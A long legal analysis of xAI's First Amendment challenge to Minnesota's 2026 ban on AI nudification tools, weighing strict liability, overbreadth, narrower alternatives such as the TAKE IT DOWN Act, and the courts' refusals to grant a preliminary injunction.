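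The state answers that the objection fails under "the forgiving framework of intermediate scrutiny" because xAI plainly knows how to find and count illegal uses of Grok. It cites no case about knowledge, and on strict scrutiny it only refers back to its earlier arguments. Its answer also concerns only xAI, though the law applies equally to a hobbyist who doesn't know what people do with his program. In effect, the state is arguing that xAI was reckless, which may be true, but the statute doesn't require the state to prove it.

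It is uncertain whether *Webster* extends to this law. The fact that Minnesota's law is civil gives the state only a weak argument that it doesn't. The offence in *Webster* was an infraction that carried only a fine, and a penalty of up to $500,000 would deter most businesses more. The Court has also long applied the First Amendment to civil damages in libel cases. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), it held that a state may not make a publisher pay for a false statement about a private person unless the publisher was at fault.

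The state's stronger argument is that Grok makes the picture itself, whereas a video shop rents films that other people made. Manufacturers are commonly liable for injuries from defective products even if they took care, and someone who copies a copyrighted work is liable even if he had no idea that it was protected. No general rule of free speech has prevented either kind of liability. But when machines do the copying, courts in copyright cases have often asked who pressed the button, and with Grok that is the user.

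*Webster* therefore probably applies to civil penalties. It probably also applies to toolmakers if the court treats the case as being about users' speech, because a company facing such penalties has a strong reason to block images of governors as sumo wrestlers along with fake nude images of classmates. A court that sees Grok as simply a product would have little reason to apply *Webster*.

Winning this point might not help xAI much. A court is unlikely to make the state prove that somebody at xAI knew about a particular picture, because the company could then escape liability by never looking. It would more likely require proof of recklessness. xAI reports that it suspended 50,000 accounts in 2026, so it can hardly deny knowing that people misuse Grok. The dispute would then be about whether its filters were good enough to show that it took the risk seriously, and xAI could lose on that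 question at trial.

### Pictures that nobody else sees

In a footnote, Minnesota answers the objection that its interest in preventing pictures from being made is weaker than its interest in preventing them from being shared. The state argues that Grok does share the picture, with the user who asked for it. It also repeats its theory that the injury happens as soon as the software makes the picture.

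The point about the user is a good one, since he may be the person the woman pictured would least want to see the image. Molly Kelly, who testified to the House committee alongside Jessica Guistolise and Megan Hurley, said that the man who made pictures of her had been her husband's best friend for 20 years. She was six months pregnant when she found out, and she stopped going to work because she didn't know where the pictures were. Her testimony offers some support to both sides. Much of what she described came from the fear that other people had the pictures, which suggests that sharing causes much of the harm. But a picture that has never left a man's phone can cause the same fear once the woman learns of it, because she can't check whether he has shared it.

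The Supreme Court has drawn a line between having a picture and supplying it, though in a different place from xAI's. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Court held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. Two years later, in *United States v. Reidel*, it held that *Stanley* gave nobody a right to sell or deliver such material. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it let states punish even private possession when the pictures show real children. So if the picture is obscene, a user who keeps it to himself may have a defence that xAI lacks. If it is an adult nude that isn't obscene, these cases don't settle anything, and the state has to rely on its theory of when the injury happens.

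That theory is hard to reconcile with the state's claim that people can make the same picture by hand. If a woman is injured as soon as the picture exists, she is injured equally when a skilled man makes it in Photoshop, which section 325E.91 exempts. The state can reply that nudification software makes the injury so common that a legislature may reasonably deal with the software first. The Supreme Court accepted in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) that a state need not address every part of a problem at once. But that reply makes the case for the law depend on how many harmful pictures the software produces, and the overbreadth argument also depends on numbers.

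### Counting the lawful and the unlawful pictures

Even if xAI is right about some or even most of these pictures, a court can strike down the whole law only if its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The Supreme Court explained how to make that comparison in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how social media companies could remove or demote posts, and NetChoice asked the courts to strike down both laws entirely. The lower courts treated the laws as if they applied mainly to feeds such as Facebook's. The Supreme Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was valid, because nobody had worked out whether the laws also covered things like direct messages or payment apps and, if so, whether those applications were constitutional.

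A court must therefore first determine everything the law covers and everyone it applies to. It then decides which of those applications violate the First Amendment and weighs them against the rest. The challenger has to supply the facts for this, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote that NetChoice's decision to attack the laws as a whole "comes at a cost". At one point in its brief, Minnesota describes a harder test, under which a challenger must show that a law has no valid application, but the Supreme Court confirmed in *Moody* that the test is less demanding in speech cases. MLex reported that the state used the less demanding test in its motion to dismiss, writing that xAI must show "a substantial number" of unconstitutional applications.

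The attorney general's office says that xAI has hardly tried to show how much lawful speech the law reaches. The complaint gives figures for abuse in 2026 (the 50,000 suspended accounts, 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and 244 arrests) but uses words such as "many" and "wide range" for lawful pictures. Several of its examples, including colouring pages and advertisements for candles, don't count because the law doesn't cover them. The state cites the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Green*, which required a "lopsided ratio" of unconstitutional applications, and says that a couple of pictures of politicians fall far short of that. It also lists four appeals court decisions from 2026, two of them from the Eighth Circuit, in which challengers failed to meet the burden that *Moody* describes.

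This is probably the state's best argument, but its figures don't measure how much lawful speech the law reaches either. Reports to the national centre concern suspected CSAM, which could include pictures of invented children, whom the Minnesota law doesn't protect. RAINN told legislators that 96 percent of manipulated images in 2023 were sexually explicit, nonconsensual and of women, but that figure predates Grok's ability to edit photographs. People made an estimated three million sexualised pictures with the new feature in January 2026, about 65 percent of all the pictures they made with it, but the estimate doesn't include how many showed a listed body part or how many of the people in them had consented. Still, all these figures support the state's argument, and xAI bears the burden of proof.

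*Moody* also makes xAI's case harder because the comparison it requires covers everything the law reaches, including every site and app that exists only to undress people. According to RAINN's handout, 16 such sites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Those visits strongly favor the state, even if most people use Grok innocently.

The state also claims that nudification technology has no "substantial or even any legitimate applications". It compares the technology to a gun with a filed-off serial number, because a federal appeals court could not think of a common-sense reason why a law-abiding person would want such a gun for self-defence. The comparison suits a dedicated nudification site but not the law's actual definition, which also covers a tool that lets a shopper see herself in a swimsuit before buying it.

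The result of the comparison depends a good deal on whether the First Amendment protects the swimwear pictures. In an invented example, people make 1,000 pictures that the law covers. Of these, 600 show adults nude without their consent, 10 are nudes of children, and 250 put people in swimwear or shorts without their consent. Another 100 show people who did consent, and the last 40 are satire or art. If Minnesota may ban the first 860, a court is unlikely to strike down the law over the other 140. But if the First Amendment also protects the 250 swimwear pictures, the count is 610 against 390, and a court could well call the 390 substantial. Satire has had most of the attention in this case, but there would have to be far more of it to change the result as much as the law's coverage of the inner thigh, which swimwear and shorts expose.

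xAI could offer evidence in place of invented numbers. In *Stevens*, the Court relied partly on the fact that the market for hunting magazines and videos, which the animal cruelty law arguably covered, was larger than the market for the cruel videos by several orders of magnitude. The company could take a random sample of edits that Minnesotans requested before 1 August, set aside those that the law doesn't cover, and sort the rest. Nobody else has those records, so a judge may be inclined to hold their absence against it. The results might also embarrass the company.

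The strict liability argument depends less on how much lawful speech the law reaches. If the First Amendment requires proof of knowledge or recklessness, a penalty without such proof is unconstitutional even when the picture is CSAM. In *Smith*, the Court struck down the ordinance without asking how many booksellers knew what they were selling. Minnesota would answer that *Moody* now requires courts to ask that question, and that the owners of dedicated nudification sites obviously know what they are offering. Still, this may be xAI's best way to attack the whole law without showing that Minnesotans make many lawful pictures with Grok.

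No court has yet attempted the comparison. AI Challenge Watch notes that Judge Frank refused the injunction in September without discussing whether xAI was likely to win on the merits. The Eighth Circuit's one-sentence order in October gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

### Relief that leaves the law in place

xAI doesn't need to bring down the whole law to get something useful. An as-applied ruling would ask only whether Minnesota may penalise this company for particular kinds of picture, and the 200 million visits to other sites would be irrelevant. The Supreme Court generally prefers to proceed in this way. In *Brockett v. Spokane Arcades* (1985), businesses that wanted to sell lawful sexual material challenged a Washington law that covered some of it along with obscenity. The Court held that when the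 challenger's own speech is protected, a judge should normally strike down only the part of the law that goes too far.

The attorney general's office says that xAI's as-applied claim "is easily dispatched" for two reasons. The first is that precedent allows the state to apply the law to child pornography, obscenity and revenge porn that Grok generates. The office overstates what *Casillas* decided about revenge porn. Even if the office were entirely right about precedent, that wouldn't defeat the claim, because xAI would be challenging the law's application to the image of the man in the Speedo.

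The second reason is that the state has not yet applied the law to xAI. But courts do hear as-applied challenges before enforcement when the threat is real enough. The couple in *Telescope Media* sued Minnesota before they had made any wedding films, and the Eighth Circuit let their claim proceed. However, they had described in some detail the films they wanted to make and the ones they would refuse. xAI would likewise have to tell the court which edits of real people it would allow if the law permitted them, and there might be few, because xAI itself bans nudification.

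If the company did that, a judge could order Ellison not to seek penalties from xAI over pictures that show no more than a thigh or a man's chest, or over pictures their subjects had agreed to. The ban on nonconsensual fake nudes would stay in force, and so would the rest of the law for everyone else. The order would not bind private citizens, so a man who disliked a picture of himself in a swimsuit could still sue xAI. The company would then have to raise the First Amendment again in its defence.

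It would also leave xAI exposed to the risk that seems to worry it most, a penalty for each fake nude that gets past its filters. To remove that risk, a judge would have to bar penalties against xAI unless the state proved knowledge or recklessness. That would help the company more than any ruling about swimwear, but it would come close to adding an element to the statute, which federal judges usually leave to the legislature.

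## Whether laws against sharing fake nudes would be enough

A law with a compelling purpose still fails strict scrutiny if a narrower law would serve that purpose equally well, and xAI says Minnesota already had narrower laws. Two state statutes on sexual deepfakes took effect on 1 August 2023, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives, and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act followed in May 2025. These laws target people who share fake nudes and mostly don't cover the companies whose software made them. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office compares relying on them to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

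### What the state has to prove

xAI doesn't have to show that the older laws work. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group*, Congress was worried that children could glimpse sexual cable channels through leaky scrambling, so it made operators scramble the channels completely or show them only late at night. Another part of the same law let any household have a channel blocked for free. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove this option wouldn't do the job. Fewer than one household in 200 had asked for blocking, but that didn't prove it, because perhaps few people had a problem or few knew they could ask.

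*Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) also dealt with a preliminary injunction. Congress had made it a crime for commercial websites to post material harmful to minors unless they checked visitors' ages. The Court kept the law blocked because filters on home computers would restrict less speech and might protect children better, since they also block foreign sites. The government had to show that filters were less effective than the law, not just that they had flaws, and it bore that burden even before trial.

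Minnesota argues in its brief that *Playboy* partly supports its law, because the Court called targeted blocking less restrictive than a ban. The state says its law is similarly targeted because xAI can switch off nudification and leave the rest of Grok running. But in *Playboy* each household chose what to block, whereas Minnesota has made the choice for everyone. The equivalent of household blocking for Grok would be a register of people who don't want anyone to edit their pictures.

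Intermediate scrutiny would be easier for the state to satisfy, but the older laws would still matter. In *McCullen*, the Court struck down buffer zones around abortion clinics, even though it considered them content-neutral, because Massachusetts had not shown that it had seriously tried narrower measures, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors. Minnesota could have a similar problem. It argues in its brief that the existing laws fail, but gives no count of prosecutions or private suits under state statutes that were by then three years old.

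### How the four laws differ

Minnesota's *Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake Depicting Intimate Parts or Sexual Acts* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes) makes it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent. The state's *Cause of Action for Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake* (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, 2025) lets the person depicted sue. The federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them.

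| | Nudification law (§ 325E.91) | State criminal law (§ 617.262) | State civil law (§ 604.32) | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Owners of tools; advertisers | Whoever shares the image | Whoever shares the image | Whoever publishes it; platforms that don't remove it |
| What triggers liability | Making the image, or letting a user make it | Giving it to anyone except the person depicted | Sharing it | Publishing it online or threatening to; ignoring a valid removal request |
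| What the image shows | Genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast | Genitals, pubic area, anus or exposed nipple; sexual acts | Same as the criminal law | Uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple; sexual conduct |
| Consent | Makes no difference | Consent to sharing prevents liability | Consent to public sharing prevents liability | Consent to publication prevents liability for fakes of adults and any removal duty |
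| Mental state | None stated | Intentional sharing by someone who knew, or should have known, of the lack of consent | Knowledge of the lack of consent | Knowing publication; for minors, also intent to abuse, humiliate, harass, degrade or arouse |
| Main exceptions | Tools that require technical skill | Public interest, research, education, medical care and others | Similar, but some require a label | For the crime: public concern, medicine, science, education and others |
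| Maximum penalty | $500,000 per access, download or use, plus private damages | Three years in prison and $5,000 | Damages, the sharer's profits and up to $100,000 for the victim | Two years in prison for adult images, three for minors; civil penalties for platforms |

For fakes of adults, the federal crime also requires that publication was meant to cause harm or did cause it. Neither the federal crime nor the two state statutes cover the man edited into a Speedo. But the state statutes count any person's exposed nipple, so a picture of the vice president without a shirt could fall within them. The criminal statute exempts pictures on a matter of public interest that are shared for a lawful public purpose. The civil statute exempts them only if the sharer clearly labels them as deepfakes and tries in good faith to stop them spreading further, conditions that largely conflict with what most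 satirists want.

The removal duty is also broader than xAI's argument suggests. The exceptions to the federal crime don't apply to it, so a platform may have to remove an intimate image even if the image bears on a matter of public concern. The person depicted only has to identify the image, sign the request, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that there was no consent. A platform isn't liable for removing a lawful image in good faith, which makes removal the safe choice. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) called the law "a weapon of mass censorship". xAI's argument, though, only requires the federal Act to restrict less speech than Minnesota's law, and it plainly does for images of people in swimwear and images of people who consent.

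The criminal statute poses a different problem for the state, because it might already apply to xAI when Grok creates a fake nude and gives it to the user, which the attorney general's office argues is dissemination. The statute defines sharing as giving the image to even one person other than the one depicted, and it protects online services only for content that someone else provided. A prosecutor would still have to show that xAI shared that picture intentionally and at least should have known that the person depicted hadn't agreed, which would be difficult when no employee has seen it.

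### How the removal duty has worked so far

Platforms had a year to prepare for the duty, which took effect on 19 May 2026. They must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The FTC (2026), the federal consumer protection agency, began enforcing the rule the day it took effect, after sending reminders to 15 companies, including X. It also wrote to 12 nudification sites, warning that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026).

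In its template for those letters, the FTC says it has reason to believe that the site is a "covered platform", the Act's term for a service with a removal duty. But the duty applies to images published on a platform, and a site that makes a fake nude and sends it privately to one customer may have published nothing that a victim could ask it to remove. The same is true of a picture that Grok Imagine makes for a user who keeps it on his phone. The duty applies to many more images on X, where the Grok account posts its pictures in public.

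The FTC seems to have issued warnings so far and filed no lawsuits. In September it was still inviting complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). This record is too short to show whether the takedown duty works. Governor Walz signed the Minnesota law 12 days before the duty applied to anyone, so legislators could not have known whether it would work either.

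Prosecutors have had longer to use the Act, because its criminal part took effect at once (CRS, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). The first person convicted was James Strahler, an Ohio man who had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). In September he was sentenced to 15 years (Cole, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026). The Act's maximum is two or three years for an offence, so most of his sentence probably reflects his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse.

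Strahler was also easy to find. One woman told police that she and her mother had received 31 calls and texts from him in nine days. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) reports that by July the newsletter Court Watch had counted three successful prosecutions, each of someone who had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the Act would work as well against an ex-boyfriend or classmate who makes a single picture.

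### Why the state says these laws come too late

Minnesota's brief makes roughly that argument. Someone has to see a fake nude before anyone can request its removal or report a crime, and a prosecutor needs a suspect who can be identified and whom the courts can reach. Meanwhile, copies may have spread to sites that ignore removal requests. In an account RAINN gave to legislators, Mallory Jones said that a man had posted fakes of her on several pornography sites with her name and face. She didn't find out for more than seven months, and by then each had hundreds of thousands of views.

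The three women who testified in February described what victims have to deal with after they discover the pictures. Megan Hurley spent her savings, partly to help identify and notify the other women in the man's collection. Jessica Guistolise, who learned of the pictures in June 2024, was afraid to leave her house for weeks. When she is at dinner with her husband, she still looks around and wonders who knows. Molly Kelly told the committee that a 12-year-old could make a fake of a classmate "in the time it takes to walk between classes", which is far less time than any removal request would take.

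Their case supports the state in a way that the state's brief doesn't mention. CNBC reported in 2025 that the man had apparently not distributed the pictures and, because the women were adults, had committed no apparent crime. Hurley testified that there are images of her online "for forever", so the facts may be worse than CNBC understood. But if CNBC was right, a law against sharing the pictures gave the women no remedy, even though they knew who had made them.

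A narrower law could fill that gap by punishing the man. HF 5114, the bill on people who use nudification tools, would punish him whether or not he shared anything. But it wouldn't help the many victims who can't identify the maker. Minnesota's approach has an advantage here because a company is usually easier to find than an anonymous user. That advantage is smaller against dedicated nudification sites, whose owners, like users, can hide abroad.

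Children in particular need their privacy protected before any image is published. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images, found a guide that advised abusers to use nudifying tools to make blackmail material. Its author claimed to have blackmailed 13-year-old girls. The federal Act does cover threats to publish, but it can help a frightened girl only after she reports the threat.

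### What the estimate of three million images shows

The state also argues that the volume of images shows existing laws have plainly not stopped them. Its best-known figure, about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X sued in 2023 over earlier research. In January 2026 the group took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It used an AI system to help sort the sample, and people reviewed the images that seemed to show children. About 65 percent of the sample was sexualised and photorealistic, which the group's figure extends to all 4.6 million images.

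The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on about 100 pictures in the sample. With a random sample that size, chance alone could make the estimate a fifth too high or too low. The error in judging who looks under 18 is harder to estimate.

The group counted a picture as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. It didn't use the prompts, so it couldn't separate edited photographs of real people from pictures of people the software had invented. Sharing many of the three million pictures may therefore have broken none of the three laws on sharing. Those laws wouldn't cover a bikini picture, however widely it was shared.

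The timing further weakens the state's inference. In January 2026 the federal ban on publishing and Minnesota's two statutes were in force, but the removal duty would not take effect for another four months, so the figure can't show that the duty fails. The figure also covers users worldwide, most of whom had no reason to fear prosecution in Minnesota. It does show that a popular tool can produce such pictures faster than victims could report them, at about 190 a minute, which supports the claim that removal by request will always lag behind.

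xAI's own figures for 2026 are more helpful to the state. Most of its 70,000 reports of suspected CSAM presumably came before the removal duty or only shortly after it, but federal law has long punished such material severely even when nobody shares it. If those sentences don't deter people from asking Grok for such images, a maximum of two years for publishing a fake of an adult may not deter many either. xAI can answer with the 244 arrests, which suggest that the reports lead somewhere. Dividing arrests by reports would be misleading, though, because one person can generate many reports and investigations take time.

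### What *Grokster* and *Cox* add

Minnesota draws on copyright law to support targeting the supplier. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), film and music companies sued two firms that gave away software for swapping files, most of which were pirated. The state quotes a Supreme Court remark that fits the problem of fake nudes fairly well: when a widely shared product is used to infringe, suing its distributor may be "the only practical alternative".

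But the Court based liability on intent, not merely on the practicality of suing the firms. It held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by what it says or does to encourage it. The two firms had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-swapping service that the courts had shut down. The Court added that failing to filter out infringement would not be enough by itself if the product had substantial lawful uses.

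The Court narrowed this kind of liability in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after receiving notices that they were pirating music. In March the Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider must intend its customers' infringement, not just know about it. To show intent, the record companies had to prove that Cox encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Minnesota filed its brief almost five months later, and its discussion of *Grokster* doesn't mention *Cox*.

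Both decisions interpret copyright law, not the First Amendment, so neither stops a legislature from imposing a stricter rule. Cox also only carried its customers' data, while Grok makes the picture. Still, the comparison now helps xAI more than the state, because it shows that the law can pursue suppliers without making them liable for every misuse. A site that advertises with "Undress Any Girl You Want" would be liable under a rule like the one in *Grokster*. xAI might be too, if Grok's "Spicy" mode amounted to encouraging misuse, but the state would have to prove that it did.

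### A law about safeguards

xAI's proposed alternatives, as the state describes them, are all existing laws. A legislature could choose something between those and Minnesota's ban, by making a company liable when it fails to take reasonable steps to stop its tool from undressing people without their consent. This would answer the state's main complaint, because it would apply before anyone shared a picture.

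California and Texas have also passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. California's 2025 law covers companies that knowingly facilitate sexual deepfakes or recklessly aid them, including businesses that keep providing services to a nudification site after receiving evidence of what it does.

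The European Union has come closest to a rule requiring safeguards. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to ban AI systems intended for making intimate pictures of real people without their consent, and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such pictures. Under that rule, a general image editor with good filters could stay on the market even if users occasionally got past them.

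A similar law in Minnesota would still be content-based, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny to it, but it would be easier to defend. xAI would have less reason to block harmless pictures for fear of one mistake, and a woman who wanted an edited picture of herself could get one. The legislature could still let the victim of a mistake recover her actual losses, and reserve the $500,000 penalty for companies that hadn't tried to prevent mistakes.

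Minnesota could fairly object that a rule requiring "reasonable" safeguards would lead to years of argument between experts over filters that only the company fully understands. A flat ban also gives xAI a stronger incentive to improve those filters, and a company's good record is little comfort to a woman whose fake nude gets through. But *Ashcroft* requires evidence that the alternative would work less well, and the state's brief compares its ban only with laws that apply after the picture exists. In *McCullen*, the Court counted it against Massachusetts that no other state had found buffer zones like its own necessary. Minnesota's law is the first of its kind in the country, so the state may have to explain why a rule about safeguards would not have been enough.

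## What the courts have decided so far

No court has decided whether the Minnesota law violates the First Amendment. The rulings so far concern only whether Ellison may enforce it while the case proceeds. By 9 September Judge Frank had refused three times to stop him, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit also refused, in a single sentence.

### A request three days before the law took effect

xAI filed its complaint on 27 July and asked for emergency relief on 29 July. News reports tend to merge the two dates. Bot Mutiny, relaying CBS Minnesota, has the company suing three days before the law took effect, but it was the motion that came three days before, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) makes clear.

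xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement against it for the length of the case. Failing that, it asked for a temporary restraining order, a shorter emergency measure, unless Minnesota promised not to enforce the law in the meantime. Frank told the two sides to look for an agreement that would leave things as they were until he could hear the motion on the usual schedule, but they couldn't reach one.

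On 31 July, Frank (2026), in *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison*, refused the restraining order. His only stated reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate." His two-page order did not mention the First Amendment. He left the request for a preliminary injunction open and set a fast timetable for it, with a hearing on 19 August.

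Minnesota also banned prediction markets this year, where people bet on events such as elections, and that ban was also due to take effect on 1 August. In the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026), the state's lawyers offered the judge this ban as a comparison, noting that opponents had filed three suits against it between 19 May and 3 June. The first came a week before the governor signed the ban, and a judge was able to rule on 27 July, the day xAI filed its complaint.

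So xAI could have sued earlier. But a plaintiff's delay is the strongest evidence against a claim of harm when the harm has already begun and the plaintiff has tolerated it. Ellison couldn't seek a penalty from xAI before 1 August, no matter how early xAI sued.

### The four factors

Federal courts in Minnesota decide requests for preliminary injunctions using a test from the Eighth Circuit's 1981 decision in *Dataphase Systems v. C L Systems*. The judge considers whether the party asking for the injunction faces irreparable harm, how that harm compares with the harm an injunction would do to the other side, how likely the party is to win, and the public interest. When the other side is the government, the judge considers the comparison of harms and the public interest together. A party that wants to block a statute must show that it is likely to win, while a fair chance may be enough in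 other cases.

Under *Dataphase*, no single factor decides whether a court should grant an injunction. But the Eighth Circuit has also held that a court may refuse one solely because the plaintiff has not shown irreparable harm, so a judge can deny the request without reaching the constitutional argument.

Harm is irreparable when money can't make up for it later. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued in August that xAI claims only commercial losses, which are "readily compensable with damages." That is doubtful, because xAI is suing Ellison in his official capacity, and federal courts generally can't order a state to pay damages for past losses. If the law turned out to be invalid, xAI probably couldn't recover any of its compliance costs. In *Iowa Utilities Board v. FCC* (1996), the Eighth Circuit accepted that a threatened economic loss is irreparable when the company can't recover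 the money. xAI would still have to show that the loss was likely and imminent. The state had a better argument on that point, since xAI had supported its motion with one declaration and a copy of a policy.

### Whether losing speech is irreparable harm by itself

xAI's easiest way to meet this requirement goes back to *Elrod v. Burns* (1976). A newly elected Democratic sheriff in Cook County, Illinois, was replacing employees who were Republicans, and some of them sued. A plurality of the Supreme Court wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms, "for even minimal periods of time, unquestionably constitutes irreparable injury." A majority adopted that sentence in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), when it blocked New York's pandemic limits on attendance at worship.

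The Eighth Circuit built a presumption on this idea in *Minnesota Citizens Concerned for Life v. Swanson* (2012). The full court said that once a plaintiff shows a likely violation of the First Amendment, the other requirements for an injunction are generally satisfied. If no other rule applied, xAI would need to show only that Minnesota's statute probably violates the First Amendment.

Two decisions from 2026 make an injunction harder to get. One is *Kohls v. Ellison*, the challenge to Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. Mary Franson, the legislator who had shared the Kamala Harris parody, voted for that law and then waited more than 16 months after it passed to ask for an injunction. The trial judge refused, and Chief Judge Colloton upheld the refusal. Franson argued that delay can't matter when speech is at stake. Colloton answered that neither *Elrod* nor the case about worship had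 involved a delay, and that the Supreme Court expects "reasonable diligence" from plaintiffs even in First Amendment cases.

Frank cited the trial court's ruling in *Kohls* when he refused the restraining order, but the two cases are only partly similar. xAI waited 83 days before filing its motion. Franson had also lived under the law without asking a court for protection, even though she faced criminal penalties for the kind of posts she said she regularly made. But Colloton set no minimum period. He asked only whether the trial judge had abused her discretion, which leaves judges considerable room to decide what counts as too long a delay.

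The other decision is the Eighth Circuit's *Maixner v. Eidsness*, from 15 July 2026. Four members of a North Dakota family had leased campsites in a county park for years. At a park board meeting they complained about the board's spending, and at the next meeting the board voted not to renew their leases. A trial judge thought this was probably unlawful retaliation and, relying on *Swanson*, presumed that the other requirements for an injunction were met. The Eighth Circuit threw out the injunction. It held that irreparable harm needs a separate inquiry, because some First Amendment claims involve no immediate loss of the freedom to speak. The Maixners could still criticise the board. They stood to lose their campsites, and they had valued the harm at $450,000.

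Minnesota treats *Maixner* as nearly decisive in its brief, but xAI is making a different kind of claim. The law forbids Grok to make certain pictures. If some of those pictures are lawful, Minnesotans lose the ability to make them with Grok while the law is in force. That loss is close to what the Supreme Court had in mind in *Elrod*.

*Rushia v. Town of Ashburnham* (1983), which the judges cited in *Maixner*, may give xAI more trouble. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, found no irreparable harm because the plaintiff had complained only that the authorities might prosecute him, not that he would lose the chance to sell his magazines. xAI likewise talked a lot about penalties and lost customers. To benefit from *Elrod*, it has to point to lost pictures, and the people who lose them are mostly Grok's users. Under the *Dataphase* test, the irreparable harm must be to the party seeking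 the injunction, so the state's argument that xAI has no speech of its own matters to irreparable harm as well as to standing.

The presumption is still in use, though. On 20 August, Stras (2026), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, considered a Minnesota law against knowingly false statements meant to stop people voting. A group that believes felons on supervised release may not vote wanted to keep saying so. Stras listed the four factors, analysed only the likelihood of success, and ordered an injunction, citing the same page of *Swanson* that the trial judge in *Maixner* had relied on. The two judges who joined him, Raymond Gruender and Jonathan Kobes, had sat in *Maixner* five weeks earlier.

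These decisions can be reconciled. A three-judge panel can't overrule the full court, so *Maixner* can't have abolished the presumption. Perhaps the presumption still applies where a law directly forbids speech, because a likely violation then means that someone is being kept from speaking now, but not where officials have punished past speech by taking away something else. On that reading, xAI has a fair claim to the presumption. But Stras's opinion doesn't discuss delay, and the voters' group was plainly defending its own speech.

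### The August hearing and the Justice Department

The lawyers spent much of the 19 August hearing arguing about the law's breadth. xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, said Minnesota could fix the law by focusing on consent and distribution, and could add a safe harbour for platforms acting in good faith, according to The Next Web. Janine Kimble, representing the state, replied that terms of service are not enough when xAI is still reporting tens of thousands of users who make such images.

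The US Justice Department had filed its statement of interest, which lets the federal government comment on a case without becoming a party to it, the day before. The department said that it shared Minnesota's goal of fighting sexual abuse imagery but objected to how the state had written its law. It argued that the law lacks the limits concerning knowledge, consent and matters of public concern found in the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the PROTECT Act, a 2003 law on CSAM. As an example, it described an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which Minnesota's law might prohibit but federal law would not.

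A state law may be stricter than federal law unless federal law preempts it, and xAI hasn't claimed preemption. The comparison with federal law therefore doesn't show that Minnesota's law is invalid. It is more useful as evidence that a legislature can write a narrower law, which matters under strict scrutiny.

The rest of the filing had less to do with free speech. The department cited executive orders calling for one national AI standard in place of "50 discordant state ones". Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* also quotes the department's warning to states not to hold back American industry while the country is "in a race with adversaries". An executive order can't override a state statute by itself, and this part of the filing was relevant at most to the public interest. The department did not ask Frank to grant the injunction.

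### The September refusal

On 4 September Frank denied the preliminary injunction because xAI had not shown irreparable harm and the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", as TechSpot quotes him. He did not reach the merits, so he did not rule on the First Amendment arguments made by xAI or the Justice Department.

On irreparable harm, the judge again relied on xAI's delay. He had no doubt that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. He also found that xAI had not shown it was likely to face penalties or lose users soon, eWeek reported.

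The point about delay infers what xAI believed from how it acted. That is reasonable, since the company has plenty of lawyers and the bill had passed almost unanimously in April. But it reveals little about anyone else. A Minnesotan who wanted a satirical picture of the governor in August lost the same thing whether xAI sued in May or in July. The inference is enough only if the court may ignore that person's loss, either because the test covers only the plaintiff's loss or because xAI can't argue on its users' behalf.

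Frank found "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Part of that finding doesn't depend on the Constitution, because a woman whose picture someone has nudified is injured whether or not the statute is valid. But he also counted in the state's favour that the legislature had enacted the law democratically, and a state's interest in enforcing a statute is much weaker if the statute is unconstitutional. The state's brief quotes an Eighth Circuit decision that it is in the public interest to uphold democratically enacted laws when they "appear harmonious with the Constitution." A court probably can't give full weight to that interest without forming at least a rough view of whether the law is valid.

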